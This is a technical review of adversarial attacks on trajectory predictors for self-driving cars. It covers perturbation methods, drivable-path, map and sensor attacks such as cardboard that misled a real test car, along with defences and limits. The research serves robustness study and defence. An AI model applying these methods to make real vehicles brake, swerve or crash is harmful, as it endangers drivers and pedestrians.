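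The objection is weak for cars. Real vehicles hardly ever touch, so predicted contact between two cars is nearly always a mistake, provided the metric uses their actual outlines. If it uses a fixed distance between centres, a threshold large enough to detect bumper-to-bumper contact will also flag cars safely side by side in neighbouring lanes.

A second objection is that a collision between two unlikely modes may be harmless. If two cars each have a 5% chance of an odd manoeuvre, and the manoeuvres would bring them together, the product is 0.25%, and a planner can reasonably give it little weight. Most of the published rates ignore probabilities and would count this case like any other. The objection is fair for networks such as AgentFormer, whose training deliberately makes the twenty futures different from one another, so that unlikely futures take up more of the twenty than their probability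 warrants. It doesn't help with the crossing, where both cars going gets 25%. A better measure would weight each collision by the probability of the modes involved:

$$\text{expected collisions} = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l\, \mathbb{1}[\text{mode } k \text{ of A hits mode } l \text{ of B}]$$

where $p_k$ and $q_l$ are the probabilities of the two cars' modes. For a joint predictor the product becomes the probability of the whole scene. Either version is only as good as the probabilities, and by the account of Wang and colleagues those are a weak point of joint models.

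An inaccurate predictor can still have a low collision rate. One that has both cars wait at the crossing forever never predicts a crash, and one that outputs twenty copies of the same cautious scene scores very well on any average over modes. Pushing the rate down too hard could also do harm, because drivers sometimes fail to give way, and the planner would get no warning of this from a predictor trained to rule out every conflict. A collision rate therefore means little unless it is reported with a displacement error, and preferably also with a check that the predictor still covers rare cases of bad driving.

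## How small a change in observed motion can break a prediction?

Two early studies found that shifting a pedestrian's observed positions by a few centimetres, or a car's by about 20, can be enough to break a prediction. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, shifted pedestrians' observed positions by 3 to 11 centimetres on average. This raised the share of cases in which six networks predicted collisions from 7–16% to 59–90%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, nearly doubled the average error of vehicle predictions with shifts of at most 20 centimetres. Newer designs have since replaced the networks in both studies, so these figures don't describe current predictors. Later experiments suggest that many newer predictors share the weakness,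 although some of those results are hard to interpret.

### What counts as a failure

Researchers first studied adversarial perturbations on image classifiers, where failure is easy to define. The attacker looks for the smallest change $R$ to an image $X$ that makes the classifier $f$ output a different label:

$$\min_R \lVert R\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(X+R)\neq f(X)$$

This definition doesn't work for a trajectory predictor, because its output consists of coordinates. Almost any change in the input moves the predicted positions by a millimetre or so, which does no harm. The attacker therefore has to choose a measure of failure $J$ and a set $C$ of permitted changes, and then solve

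$$\max_{R\in C}\; J\big(f(X+R)\big)$$

A typical $C$ lets each observed position move by at most some distance $\epsilon$. For $J$, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, list the objectives that attackers have used:

- the average or final displacement error;
- the error in one chosen direction, which can make a car that is driving straight on appear to turn or brake;
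- closeness to a false path that the attacker has picked;
- closeness to the self-driving car's own path, which makes the predictor forecast a collision that won't happen.

Measured robustness also depends on what the new prediction is compared with. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TrajPAC*, distinguish label robustness, which requires the prediction to stay within a set distance of the person's actual path, from pure robustness, which requires it to stay close to what the network predicted before the change. They tested 15 pedestrians and allowed every observed coordinate in the scene to shift by up to 3 centimetres. For AgentFormer, they found shifts for which the error exceeded 1 metre in 13 of the 15 cases. They found a shift that moved a prediction more than half a metre from all of the original ones in only 3 cases. The first count is higher partly because it includes errors that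 AgentFormer already made on the unchanged input.

The threshold for counting a prediction as broken also affects the results. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counted a vehicle prediction as broken once it was off by an average of 2 metres sideways, or 3 metres forwards or backwards. The attacked predictions were off by 2.01 to 2.33 metres sideways and 3.01 to 3.21 metres forwards or backwards. These errors mostly reflect the threshold, because the method looks for the smallest change that crosses it, and a determined attacker could cause larger ones.

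### Steering pedestrians into a predicted collision

Saadatnejad and colleagues defined failure as a predicted collision. The advantage is that nobody needs to know what a person would have done after walking the altered path, since people avoid each other whichever way they come. The attack changes the observed path of one person, the candidate, and leaves the neighbours' paths alone. Let $d_{j,t}(R)$ be the distance between the predicted positions of the candidate and neighbour $j$ at future step $t$. The attack succeeds if

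$$d_{j,t}(R) < 0.2\ \text{m} \quad\text{for some } j \text{ and } t$$

while no observed position has moved by more than 0.2 metres. They set the limit with ordinary sensing in mind, because the best methods for locating people were off by more than that on average.

The attacker still has to pick a neighbour and a moment. With ten neighbours and twelve future steps there are 120 possible meeting points. Pulling the candidate towards all of them at once wastes most of the effort on people far away. Aiming at the nearest one is better, but the nearest need not be the easiest, because the network may predict that this neighbour steps aside. The method that Saadatnejad and colleagues call soft attention leaves the choice to the optimisation. It gives every meeting point a weight $w_{j,t}$ and adjusts the weights together with the change $R$:

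$$\min_{R,\,W}\; \sum_{j,t} w_{j,t}\tanh\big(d_{j,t}(R)\big) + \lambda_r\lVert R\rVert - \lambda_w\lVert W\rVert, \qquad w_{j,t}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j,t}w_{j,t}=1$$

The first term pulls the candidate towards the meeting points that have large weights. Because tanh flattens with distance, moving a centimetre closer to someone 1 metre away lowers the sum about forty times as much as moving a centimetre closer to someone 3 metres away. The second term keeps the change small. The third favours unequal weights, and by the end nearly all the weight is on a single meeting point.

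The attack solves this problem with projected gradient descent, the standard method for such attacks. The gradient measures how a small shift in each observed coordinate would change the objective. The attacker moves every coordinate slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, then projects the result back into the permitted set. For example, if a step takes a coordinate 0.23 metres from its original value, the projection reduces the change to 0.20 metres. The attack repeats this up to 100 times and stops at the first predicted collision, which is why the average change is usually far below the limit. This is a white-box attack because computing the gradients requires full access to the network.

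| Network | Collision rate before | Collision rate after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social-Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social-GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| Directional-Pooling (D-Pool) | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

All six networks date from 2016 to 2020. The last two used different data or preprocessing, so their lower rates don't show that they are more robust.

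Random errors do far less damage than optimised ones. On D-Pool, random noise averaging 20 centimetres per position raised the collision rate only to 17.6%. The rate reached 44.7% when the optimisation pulled the candidate towards everyone at once, 84.8% when it aimed at the nearest meeting point, and 88.0% when it used soft attention. Having a specific target therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain over pulling towards everyone, and soft attention adds only about three percentage points. The comparison with noise also limits what the study implies for everyday driving, where a sensor error may well be as large as an adversarial change but is very unlikely to point in the worst direction at every time step.

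The networks did respond to neighbours to some extent. In one scene, Saadatnejad and colleagues ran an attack that treated the neighbours' predicted paths as fixed. It failed to cause a collision because the network's actual predictions moved the neighbours out of the way. An attack that accounted for these reactions succeeded in the same scene. In a separate test, they sent two simulated pedestrians across each other's path a thousand times for each possible meeting time. Both D-Pool and Social-LSTM often predicted a collision. The collision rate didn't fall steadily as meeting times got later, even though later meetings leave more room to react, and both networks did poorly at some intermediate times.

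### Other networks and the last observed position

Changes optimised against one network often worked on another. Among the four networks that used the same data, transferred changes caused collisions in 41% to 88% of cases. An attacker might therefore be able to develop the changes on a similar network, without access to the one in the car. Transfer may need larger changes, though. The transferred example that Saadatnejad and colleagues illustrate has an average shift of 15 centimetres, more than three times the usual 4 centimetres for attacks on D-Pool.

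The exception was the social-force model, a hand-written simulation from the 1990s in which pedestrians repel each other somewhat like charged particles. It predicted no collisions before the attack and collisions in 0.6% to 1.3% of cases afterwards, compared with 41% to 88% for transfers between networks. This is unsurprising because avoiding others is an explicit rule in the model, though the rule comes with lower accuracy. The test was also easier than the one used on the networks. Saadatnejad and colleagues only transferred changes to the social-force model and never optimised one against it, so a small change might still defeat it.

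The networks also depended heavily on the last observed position. When Saadatnejad and colleagues added noise to one position at a time, noise on the last one changed the prediction the most. Their attack also shifted the most recent positions the furthest. *TrajPAC* reports a similar tendency for four later pedestrian networks, though based on a single scene.

Much of this sensitivity comes from extrapolating recent velocity. If a predictor simply continues the last observed velocity for twelve steps, moving the last observed position 5 centimetres to the left changes the apparent velocity by 5 centimetres per step and moves the final predicted position by 65 centimetres. Any predictor that relies heavily on recent velocity will magnify small errors in this way, whether or not it is a neural network. The social-force model starts from the same velocities, so its advantage must come from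 the repulsion it then applies between the two people.

### Attacks on vehicle predictions

Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who drives near the self-driving car along a slightly altered path. By default, they let each position move by at most 1 metre, roughly the room a car has on each side in a 3.7-metre lane. They also kept speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes within three standard deviations of the average in the data. These limits don't establish whether anyone could drive such paths in traffic.

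They used six measures of failure: average error, final error, and average deviation to the left, right, front and rear. The directional measures are

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{s}_t - s_t)\cdot r_t$$

where $r_t$ is a vector of length one that points in the chosen direction. If a prediction lies 1, 2 and 3 metres to the left of the true path at three successive steps, the deviation to the left is 2 metres and the deviation to the right is −2. Someone who wants to fake a lane change needs an error to one particular side, so a large average error in the wrong direction would be useless.

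The attack targeted three networks, FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, on 100 random scenes from each of three datasets: Apolloscape (city streets), NGSIM (freeways) and nuScenes. Averaged over all combinations, it raised the average displacement error by 167% and the final error by 150%. Predictions missed by 2.03 metres sideways and 3.84 metres along the road, and 62.2% of attacks caused an average deviation of more than 1.85 metres, half a lane width. That threshold is sensible for sideways errors, because the car then seems to enter another lane, but it means much less for errors along the road.

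Most of the finer analysis used Apolloscape, where the networks see three seconds of motion and predict the next three.

| Attack on Apolloscape | Average error | Final error | Sideways deviation | Deviation along the road | Over 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, shifts up to 1 m | +239% | +206% | 2.49 m | 6.31 m | 53.6% |
| One forecast, shifts up to 0.2 m | +86% | +80% | 1.31 m | 1.40 m | 27% |
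| Every forecast for 3 s, shifts up to 1 m | +142% | +127% | 0.95 m | 1.55 m | 22% |

The last row is probably the most relevant to driving. A planner receives a new forecast at every time step, so a single bad one may have little effect. To mislead the planner for three seconds, the attacker needs one altered path that works for all the forecasts in that time. This requirement cuts the sideways deviation by more than half.

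If the last two observed positions each shift by 20 centimetres in opposite directions, a predictor that continued the last velocity would be off by an average of 1.6 metres over six steps, ignoring any limit on acceleration. The neural networks were off by 1.31 metres sideways. Zhang and colleagues did not attack a simple extrapolation model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the measured weakness is specific to neural networks.

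Zhang and colleagues also tested a black-box attack, which needs no gradients because the attacker only feeds inputs to the network and sees its outputs. They kept ten candidate changes and repeatedly moved them towards the best ones found so far. This did about as much damage as the white-box attack, though with somewhat larger changes. The search is fairly easy because there are only a few positions to alter.

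Changes transferred less evenly between these networks than between the pedestrian networks. About 90% of transferred changes raised the error. Changes made for the other two networks caused 61% to 65% as much error on FQA as on the network they came from, but only about 16% as much on Trajectron++. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because Trajectron++ uses more features of the motion, which changes tuned to a simpler network don't fully exploit.

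Accuracy on ordinary input did not reliably predict robustness. Trajectron++ was the most accurate on all three datasets without an attack, but FQA had lower errors under attack on Apolloscape and NGSIM. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones barely affect it. An attacker therefore has fewer useful positions to change, but changing either of the last two still has a large effect. This is consistent with the pedestrian result, where dependence on the last position was the weakness.

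The error under attack stayed about the same when Zhang and colleagues removed half or all of the surrounding agents. The attack also kept 95% of its effect in 75 scenes where the attackers had to predict the surrounding traffic themselves when designing the path, rather than knowing in advance how it would move.

### Three cases with a planner

Zhang and colleagues traced what selected attacks on GRIP++ would do to a self-driving car's decisions.

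In one scene, a car drives alongside the self-driving car and stays in its lane. The attack shifted this car's observed positions by up to 0.5 metres, which raised the average leftward deviation of its predicted path from 0.18 to 1.27 metres over three seconds. The predicted path then crossed the self-driving car's path, as if the other car were changing lanes. Under the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the self-driving car would brake at 12 metres per second squared to try to stop before the crossing point. That exceeds the software's configured maximum and what most cars can manage on a dry road.

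In another scene, the neighbouring vehicle did change lanes, but the attack hid it. The deviation to the right doubled from 0.61 to 1.22 metres, and the predicted paths went straight ahead. The self-driving car detected the lane change 2.5 seconds later than it would have without the attack. This case is arguably more worrying than the false alarm because the danger is real and the planner has less time to respond.

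The third attack faked braking by a car about 10 metres ahead. The rearward deviation rose from 0.22 to 2.99 metres, and at one point the predicted path was half as long as before, so the planner slowed down.

Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the fake lane change in a simulator running the complete Apollo 6.0 software, and the car braked. These are chosen examples, so they show that a bad forecast can make a car brake, but not how often it would. The half-metre limit in the first case is also well above the 20 centimetres at which the average error nearly doubled.

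### The first defences

Both studies tried defences, which helped only partly. Saadatnejad and colleagues trained D-Pool further on a mix of ordinary data and their own adversarial examples, with shifts limited to 3 centimetres. On a separate test set, the collision rate under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.7%. Without an attack it fell from 7.3% to 6.5%, while the average error rose from 0.57 to 0.60 metres. Training on random noise instead left the collision rate under attack almost unchanged, at 36.1%.

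They also tried smoothing the observed path with a fourth-order polynomial before giving it to D-Pool. In the original test, with the 20-centimetre limit, this reduced the collision rate from 88.0% to 61.6%. When the attack took the smoothing into account, the rate rose to 72.0%, so about 40% of the reduction had depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the defence. They retrained the vehicle networks with random changes to half of the paths and smoothed all the paths by averaging three neighbouring positions. Together these steps lowered the error under attack by 26% but raised the error on ordinary traffic by 11%. Smoothing without retraining did worse on both measures, lowering the error under attack by 13% and raising the error on ordinary traffic by 28%.

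A more selective version smoothed only suspicious paths. Adversarial paths tend to speed up and slow down more erratically than normal ones, and a threshold on this variation caught 88% of them but also flagged 27% of normal paths. If one path in a thousand were adversarial, there would be about 300 false alarms for every attack caught. The selective version lowered the error under attack by 12% and raised the error without an attack by 6%.

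The effect of smoothing also varied across the case studies. Retraining with smoothing reduced the braking in the fake lane change from 12 to 6 metres per second squared, and smoothing worked well against the fake braking. It did not reveal the hidden lane change, because that adversarial path was already smooth.

### Do newer predictors hold up better?

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in one case, shifting the observed motion by less than 10 centimetres moved the output of EqMotion, a pedestrian network, by more than 2 metres. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) still describes even state-of-the-art predictors as highly vulnerable to mild perturbations. Both papers propose defences based on averaging predictions over noisy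 copies of the input.

For vehicles, in *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) attacked three newer networks on drone recordings of German roundabouts. The table gives minADE with six modes for networks trained on the same recordings, with the changes in observed motion optimised against the network being tested.

| Network | No attack | Shifts up to 0.25 m | Shifts up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
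| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 1.82 m | 2.32 m |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 14.48 m | 14.49 m |
| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 10.18 m | 10.23 m |

Two of the three networks, AutoBot and Wayformer, made large errors after shifts of a quarter of a metre, but the shifts themselves may not be the cause. The errors barely depend on the size of the shift or on which network it was designed to attack. Changes made for ADAPT, for example, also gave Wayformer an error of about 10.2 metres. The paper interprets this as transfer between networks and warns that attackers would not need access to the network in the car. The networks may instead have reacted to something common to all the altered data, such as the smoothing in the procedure. Putting unattacked paths through the same processing would settle the question. The result for ADAPT looks more like a normal adversarial effect, because its error grows with the permitted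 shift.

Newer attacks also need less information. The attack by Li and colleagues requires only knowing whether each attempt has crossed the failure threshold. It starts with a large change that succeeds, then gradually moves back towards the original path while still crossing the threshold. It faked manoeuvres in 76% to 81% of cases for GRIP++ and for Trajectron++ without a map, and in 41% for Trajectron++ with one. A map helps because the attacker can't alter it. Li and colleagues report changes of no more than 0.45 metres, but they calculate the size as a mean squared error. If the values are in square metres, the typical shift is up to 0.67 metres.

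### Why do such small changes work?

Saadatnejad and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the networks lack an inductive bias towards avoiding collisions, meaning that nothing in their design favours collision-free paths. The other is that limited training data leaves much of the space of possible inputs uncovered, and the attack finds inputs in those gaps. Neither of the two early studies distinguishes between these explanations.

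The social-force model is the best evidence that the networks fail because they lack an avoidance rule, but it also differs from them in nearly every other respect, including needing far less data. A missing rule also can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks by Zhang and colleagues on vehicle predictors worked equally well when there was nobody else in the scene to avoid.

Several results fit the idea that predictors fail on inputs their training data didn't cover. Erratic acceleration is rare in recorded traffic and common in adversarial paths, and training with random changes reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack by 24%. In the roundabout experiments, AutoBot, Wayformer and a fourth network, FJMP, had smaller errors under attack after training on the larger and more varied Argoverse 2 data, but ADAPT did not. The fine-tuning result for D-Pool is ambiguous because adversarial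 examples both fill gaps in the training data and give the network practice with people on course for a collision, and either could explain the improvement. Random noise didn't help, which suggests that extra variety matters only if it includes the harmful directions.

The two explanations may be linked. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi et al., 2022) measured how much each input contributed to the accuracy of several predictors. Only the target's own past mattered on standard benchmarks, but the same kinds of network made some use of other agents on data with richer interactions. A network may therefore fail to learn avoidance because doing so would improve its accuracy on the training data very little.

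Extrapolation probably also accounts for much of both results. It would explain why the latest positions matter most, why changes transfer between networks, and why removing other traffic makes no difference. But it can't explain why the predicted neighbours so often fail to step aside. To separate the causes, researchers could train the same network with and without an avoidance rule, on increasing amounts of data, and attack each version directly, with a constant-velocity model as a baseline.

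## Could such inputs occur on a real road?

Some of these inputs could occur on a real road, but many of the altered paths in the early studies describe motion that no car can make. When researchers allow only drivable paths, the attacks are weaker but still work. They raised the average prediction error by 15% to 32% in one test on recorded city traffic, and about fivefold in another on left turns in a driving simulator. Attackers also usually need a copy of the predictor or of a similar one. In the trials closest to a real attack, cardboard beside a parked car misled the software of a test car that drove past at 5 to 10 km/h.

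### Motion that no car can make

Suppose an attacker shifts one observed position by a distance $\delta$ and leaves the positions before and after it alone. The car's apparent acceleration at that moment then changes by

$$\Delta a = \frac{2\delta}{\Delta t^2}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between observations. With ten observations per second, a shift of 5 centimetres changes the acceleration by 10 metres per second squared, about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. With two per second, as in nuScenes and Apolloscape, the same shift changes it by only 0.4. A limit in centimetres therefore means little without the sampling rate.

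Sparse sampling also leaves out what the car did between observations. Zhang and colleagues kept speed and acceleration within the range found in the data, but Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *AdvDO* that this range is unrealistic. Accelerations computed from nuScenes positions exceed 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. When Cao and colleagues applied Zhang and colleagues' method to nuScenes, 9% to 14% of the altered paths contained turns too tight for a real vehicle.

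### Changing the driving instead of the positions

Cao and colleagues avoid impossible paths by altering the car's acceleration and steering. A simple vehicle model then computes the positions:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t\,\Delta t\,(\cos\theta_t,\ \sin\theta_t)$$

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \kappa_t\,v_t\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{t+1} - v_t = a_t\,\Delta t$$

Here $p$ is the position, $v$ the speed, $\theta$ the heading, $a$ the acceleration and $\kappa$ the curvature (one divided by the turning radius). If $a$ and $\kappa$ stay within the limits of a real vehicle, a car can follow the path.

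Drivable changes can still have large effects on a prediction. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and, in the last observed second, follows a gentle curve with a radius of 100 metres. It turns by about 6 degrees and moves half a metre to the side. A predictor that extended the new heading for six seconds would put the car more than 6 metres off its original line.

The attack first reconstructs a smooth path between the recorded positions, because acceleration and curvature can't be computed reliably from points half a second apart. It then uses gradients to adjust both quantities to increase the prediction error. Penalties discourage paths that come close to other vehicles, stray more than about a metre from the original or exceed the vehicle's limits. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the resulting paths and, on average, thought about two of them broke traffic rules.

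The table gives average errors in metres on 150 nuScenes scenes, with two seconds of input and six to predict.

| Network | No attack | Zhang and colleagues | Same, with real vehicle limits | AdvDO, present state fixed | AdvDO, present state free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
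| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

The older attack has almost no effect when it must respect real vehicle limits, probably because it shrinks the whole change to the path until every step is within those limits, so one sharp turn shrinks the rest of the change too. AdvDO searches directly among drivable paths, and its free version does more damage than the older attack did without proper limits.

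Cao and colleagues report that the free version of the attack raised general error measures by more than 50%. It raised planning-aware measures, which give more weight to agents that affect the self-driving car's own plan, by more than 37%. The share of predictions that left the drivable area rose from 5–10% to 10–18%. The attack also changed the forecasts for other agents, though less than those for the attacking car.

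The last two columns of the table differ in how the altered path may end. In the free version, the car can end the observed period with a different position, speed or heading, but the error is still measured against the recorded future. Part of that error may come from the network responding correctly to a car that is heading somewhere else. In the fixed version, the car ends exactly where it was in the recording and can still follow its recorded future path, so the increases of 15% to 32% are a cleaner measure of the network's failure.

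### Keeping the future consistent with the past

In their work on realistic attacks, Schumann and colleagues at TU Delft give the example of a driver who wants to hide a planned left turn across the path of an oncoming self-driving car. An attack might alter the driver's approach so that the network predicts the driver will go straight on. But if the altered approach makes the left turn impossible, the driver will have to go straight on, and the prediction is right. A test that compares the prediction with the recorded left turn would still count it as a failure.

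Their method therefore changes acceleration and curvature in both the observed and future parts of the path, and keeps the future part close to the recorded manoeuvre. The maximum distance is 0.9 metres, the room that a 1.7-metre-wide car has on each side in a 3.5-metre lane. They attacked Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator. The model predicted 1.2 seconds of motion from 1.2 seconds of input, at ten positions per second. The table shows attacks on the final error, which did the most damage of the realistic attacks.

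| What the attack changes | Largest shift in observed path | Average error | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Observed positions | 0.77 m | 3.98 m | 51.9 m/s² |
| Observed positions, method of Zhang and colleagues | 0.59 m | 2.28 m | 43.7 m/s² |
| Observed acceleration and curvature | 0.86 m | 1.06 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| Same, with the future path constrained | 0.46 m | 0.58 m | 1.1 m/s² |

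The added error falls by nearly 90% between the second row and the last. The attacks on positions require average accelerations of four to five times gravity, so they mostly show how the network handles nonsensical input. The row for Zhang and colleagues is somewhat unfair to their method, because the method takes its limits from the data and this dataset includes several collisions with extreme accelerations.

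An error of 0.58 metres is still five times the normal one, but it is small compared with the width of a lane. It may overstate the failure a little, because it is measured against the recorded future, and the altered path may run up to 0.9 metres to the side of that. The error grows by a larger factor than in AdvDO's fixed version, but this doesn't show that Trajectron++ is less robust here, because the normal error over 1.2 seconds is so small that even a modest increase multiplies it several times.

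Changing the future as well as the past also let Schumann and colleagues search for paths that do hit the self-driving car while the network still predicts the original, safe turn. A test that alters only the past can't find such cases, because its future is always the recorded drive. Earlier attacks were designed to make the network predict a collision that wouldn't happen.

When the altered paths were drivable, 72% of them led to a collision, although fewer than 2% of the 100 futures the network sampled for each scene contained one. The largest shift in the observed path averaged only 5 to 7 centimetres, and the predictions were about as close to the recorded future as without an attack. Schumann and colleagues made each forecast at the point where the self-driving car could only just stop before the intersection, so a wrong forecast leaves hardly any time to react.

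This result is weaker evidence about the network than the 72% makes it appear. The published runs limited acceleration and curvature but did not keep the future path near the recorded one. Changing the acceleration by 2 metres per second squared, the most the method allows, moves a car about 1.4 metres along its path in 1.2 seconds, which can turn a narrow miss into a crash. If the observed motion is almost identical before the miss and the crash, no predictor can determine which will follow. A good predictor could at most give the crash a realistic probability, and the planner would have to allow for that possibility.

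### What the attacker has to know

AdvDO is a white-box attack, so it needs the network's parameters. It also assumes that the attacker knows in advance how every other agent will move. Cao and colleagues defend these strong assumptions with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the opponent knows how it works. That is a sensible basis for designing defences, but the resulting error measures how bad a well-informed attack could be rather than how likely one is.

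An attacker who doesn't have the network's parameters can use changes computed on another network. In AdvDO's tests, changes kept at least 77% of their effect when transferred between versions of the same network with and without a map. They also transferred between AgentFormer and Trajectron++, though less well.

Many black-box attacks, which work from the network's outputs alone, use the size of the error after each attempt to decide what to try next. DTP-Attack, by Li and colleagues, only needs to know whether the forecast crossed the failure threshold. It works back towards the original path by alternating steps that vary the path at about the same overall distance from the original with steps that move it closer. It keeps a step only if the forecast still crosses the threshold. In one example, the mean squared change to the path fell from 9.48 to 1.20 after 24 queries and to 0.29 after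 2,007.

Li and colleagues tested GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on nuScenes and Apolloscape, and Trajectron++ with a map on nuScenes. They used 100 scenes from each dataset, with up to 1,000 queries per scene. The success rates of 41% to 81% for faked manoeuvres include only paths that also pass a drivability check. This check uses the vehicle model from *SA-Attack* (2024), an earlier attack that fits a smooth, drivable path to the shifted positions.

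In a separate test, the attack aimed for large errors in any direction. Average errors rose by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2, and the share of predictions that left the road rose in every configuration. For Trajectron++, that share rose from 1.5% to 24.4% on Apolloscape and from 0.3% to 5.9% on nuScenes with a map. The factor of 4.2 is from a case with a normal error of 1.00 metre and a success threshold of 3.5 metres, so any successful attack at least tripled the error.

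Even an attacker who needs only yes-or-no answers would struggle to get them on a real road, because each answer comes from comparing the network's forecast for a car with the path that car then drove. Attackers know where they intend to drive, but from outside a self-driving car they can't see its forecast, only whether it brakes or swerves. At two forecasts per second, 1,000 queries would take more than eight minutes, and the scene would have to stay the same throughout. In practice the attacker would need a private copy of the predictor and a good guess at the traffic situation. The guess may be easier to get than the copy, since Zhang and colleagues' attack lost little of its effect when they had to predict the surrounding traffic.

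Someone must then drive the computed path, and Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* that this is hard to do precisely enough. They add that many such paths work only if the self-driving car travels at the speed the attacker expected. None of the three attacks above was tested with a human driving the attacking car, so it is unclear how much of their effect would survive ordinary steering errors.

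### Changes to the map or the road

Attackers who can change the map don't have to drive. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker can access the server from which a self-driving car downloads its map. They attack four networks on nuScenes. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer take the map as an image, while PGP and LaPred take it as a list of points along the lanes. The table gives minADE with ten modes, in metres.

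| Network | No attack | White-box, gradual changes | White-box, at most 50 pixels flipped | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2.37 | 4.43 | 3.45 | 2.71 |
| AgentFormer | 1.45 | 2.59 | 2.31 | 1.70 |
| PGP | 0.94 | 1.61 | – | 1.26 |
| LaPred | 1.22 | 1.73 | – | 1.41 |

Averaged over the attacks on each network, the increase in error ranged from 29% for LaPred's average error to 110% for PGP's final error. In one example, Trajectron++ predicted a turn in the wrong direction.

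The gradual changes to map images are the least realistic. They alter each pixel by at most 3% of its range, but the stored images contain only zeros and ones, so rounding would remove the attack. Flipping up to 50 of the 10,000 pixels survives rounding, as does moving lane points by up to 1 metre. In both cases, Zheng and colleagues optimised a separate change for each agent and moment. A car downloads one map and uses it for every agent, so a real attacker would need a single change that works for many agents at many times, which is harder. Anyone able to alter the map on the server could probably also mislead the planner directly, since planners use the map too.

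Other changes to the scene don't require an attacker. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, searched automatically for realistic scenes in which predicted paths leave the road. The best networks predicted no off-road paths on the original benchmark scenes, but more than 60% of those scenes could be altered so that the networks failed. Bahari and colleagues report that scenes like the altered ones exist in the real world.

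The search found a harmful alteration for 60% of scenes, but the share of unfamiliar roads on which a predictor would fail could be much lower. Still, this result is harder to dismiss than failures caused by crafted paths, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the network or wanting to cause harm.

### From simulation to a real car

To test whether bad forecasts lead to crashes, Cao and colleagues connected the attacked predictors to two simulated planners. One follows fixed rules and keeps to the middle of the lane. The other repeatedly computes the best path over a short horizon and can swerve. When each made one six-second plan and never updated it, the rule-based planner collided in 26 of 150 scenes and the swerving planner in 10. When both replanned every half second, as a real car would, collisions fell to 12 and 7. The swerving planner also left the road in 23 scenes. The rule-based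 planner never did, but it couldn't dodge oncoming cars.

These counts probably overestimate real crashes because the other vehicles replay their recorded motion and can't react. In one illustrated case, the self-driving car stops for no reason and the vehicle behind runs into it, where a real driver might have braked. *AdvDO* also gives no collision count for the same planners without an attack, so it's unclear how many of the crashes the attack caused.

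A more recent approach manipulates the car's sensors. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) digitally added a fixed pattern to vehicles in nuScenes camera recordings. As the viewing angle changed, the vehicle's detected position drifted, and the predictor forecast that it would cut in. This caused hard braking (at least 3 metres per second squared) in up to seven of the eight scenes used to optimise the pattern (87.5%), and in 48% to 67% of scenes not used to optimise it.

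Some of the braking may have had little to do with the intended illusion. When Ju and colleagues left out the part of the optimisation that moves the detected position, the position shifted by only 12 centimetres, but the software still braked hard in 16% of cases with one planner and 23% with the other. Patterns also transferred poorly between detectors. A pattern made for one detector moved the position by 43 to 68 centimetres on that detector, but by at most 13 centimetres on another. Ju and colleagues did not paint a real vehicle for the study.

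Lou and colleagues placed two pieces of cardboard near a parked car and drove a real test car with a laser scanner past it at about 5 or 10 km/h. The cardboard distorted the parked car's detected position and heading, and the predictor forecast that the car would pull out. A trial counted as a success if the test car's planned path changed by more than a metre on average. This happened in 18 of 20 trials, but never when the cardboard was placed at random. In another series, moving the cardboard by 30 centimetres reduced the success rate to one in five.

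Such sensor attacks also avoid the objection about impossible motion, because nobody has to drive a computed path. The parked car stays still while its detected state changes, and the detected heading can even reverse from one observation to the next, which no real car could do. The drivability limits in *AdvDO* and the Delft work are therefore the right test for an attacker who drives, but they don't cover every input that can reach a predictor.

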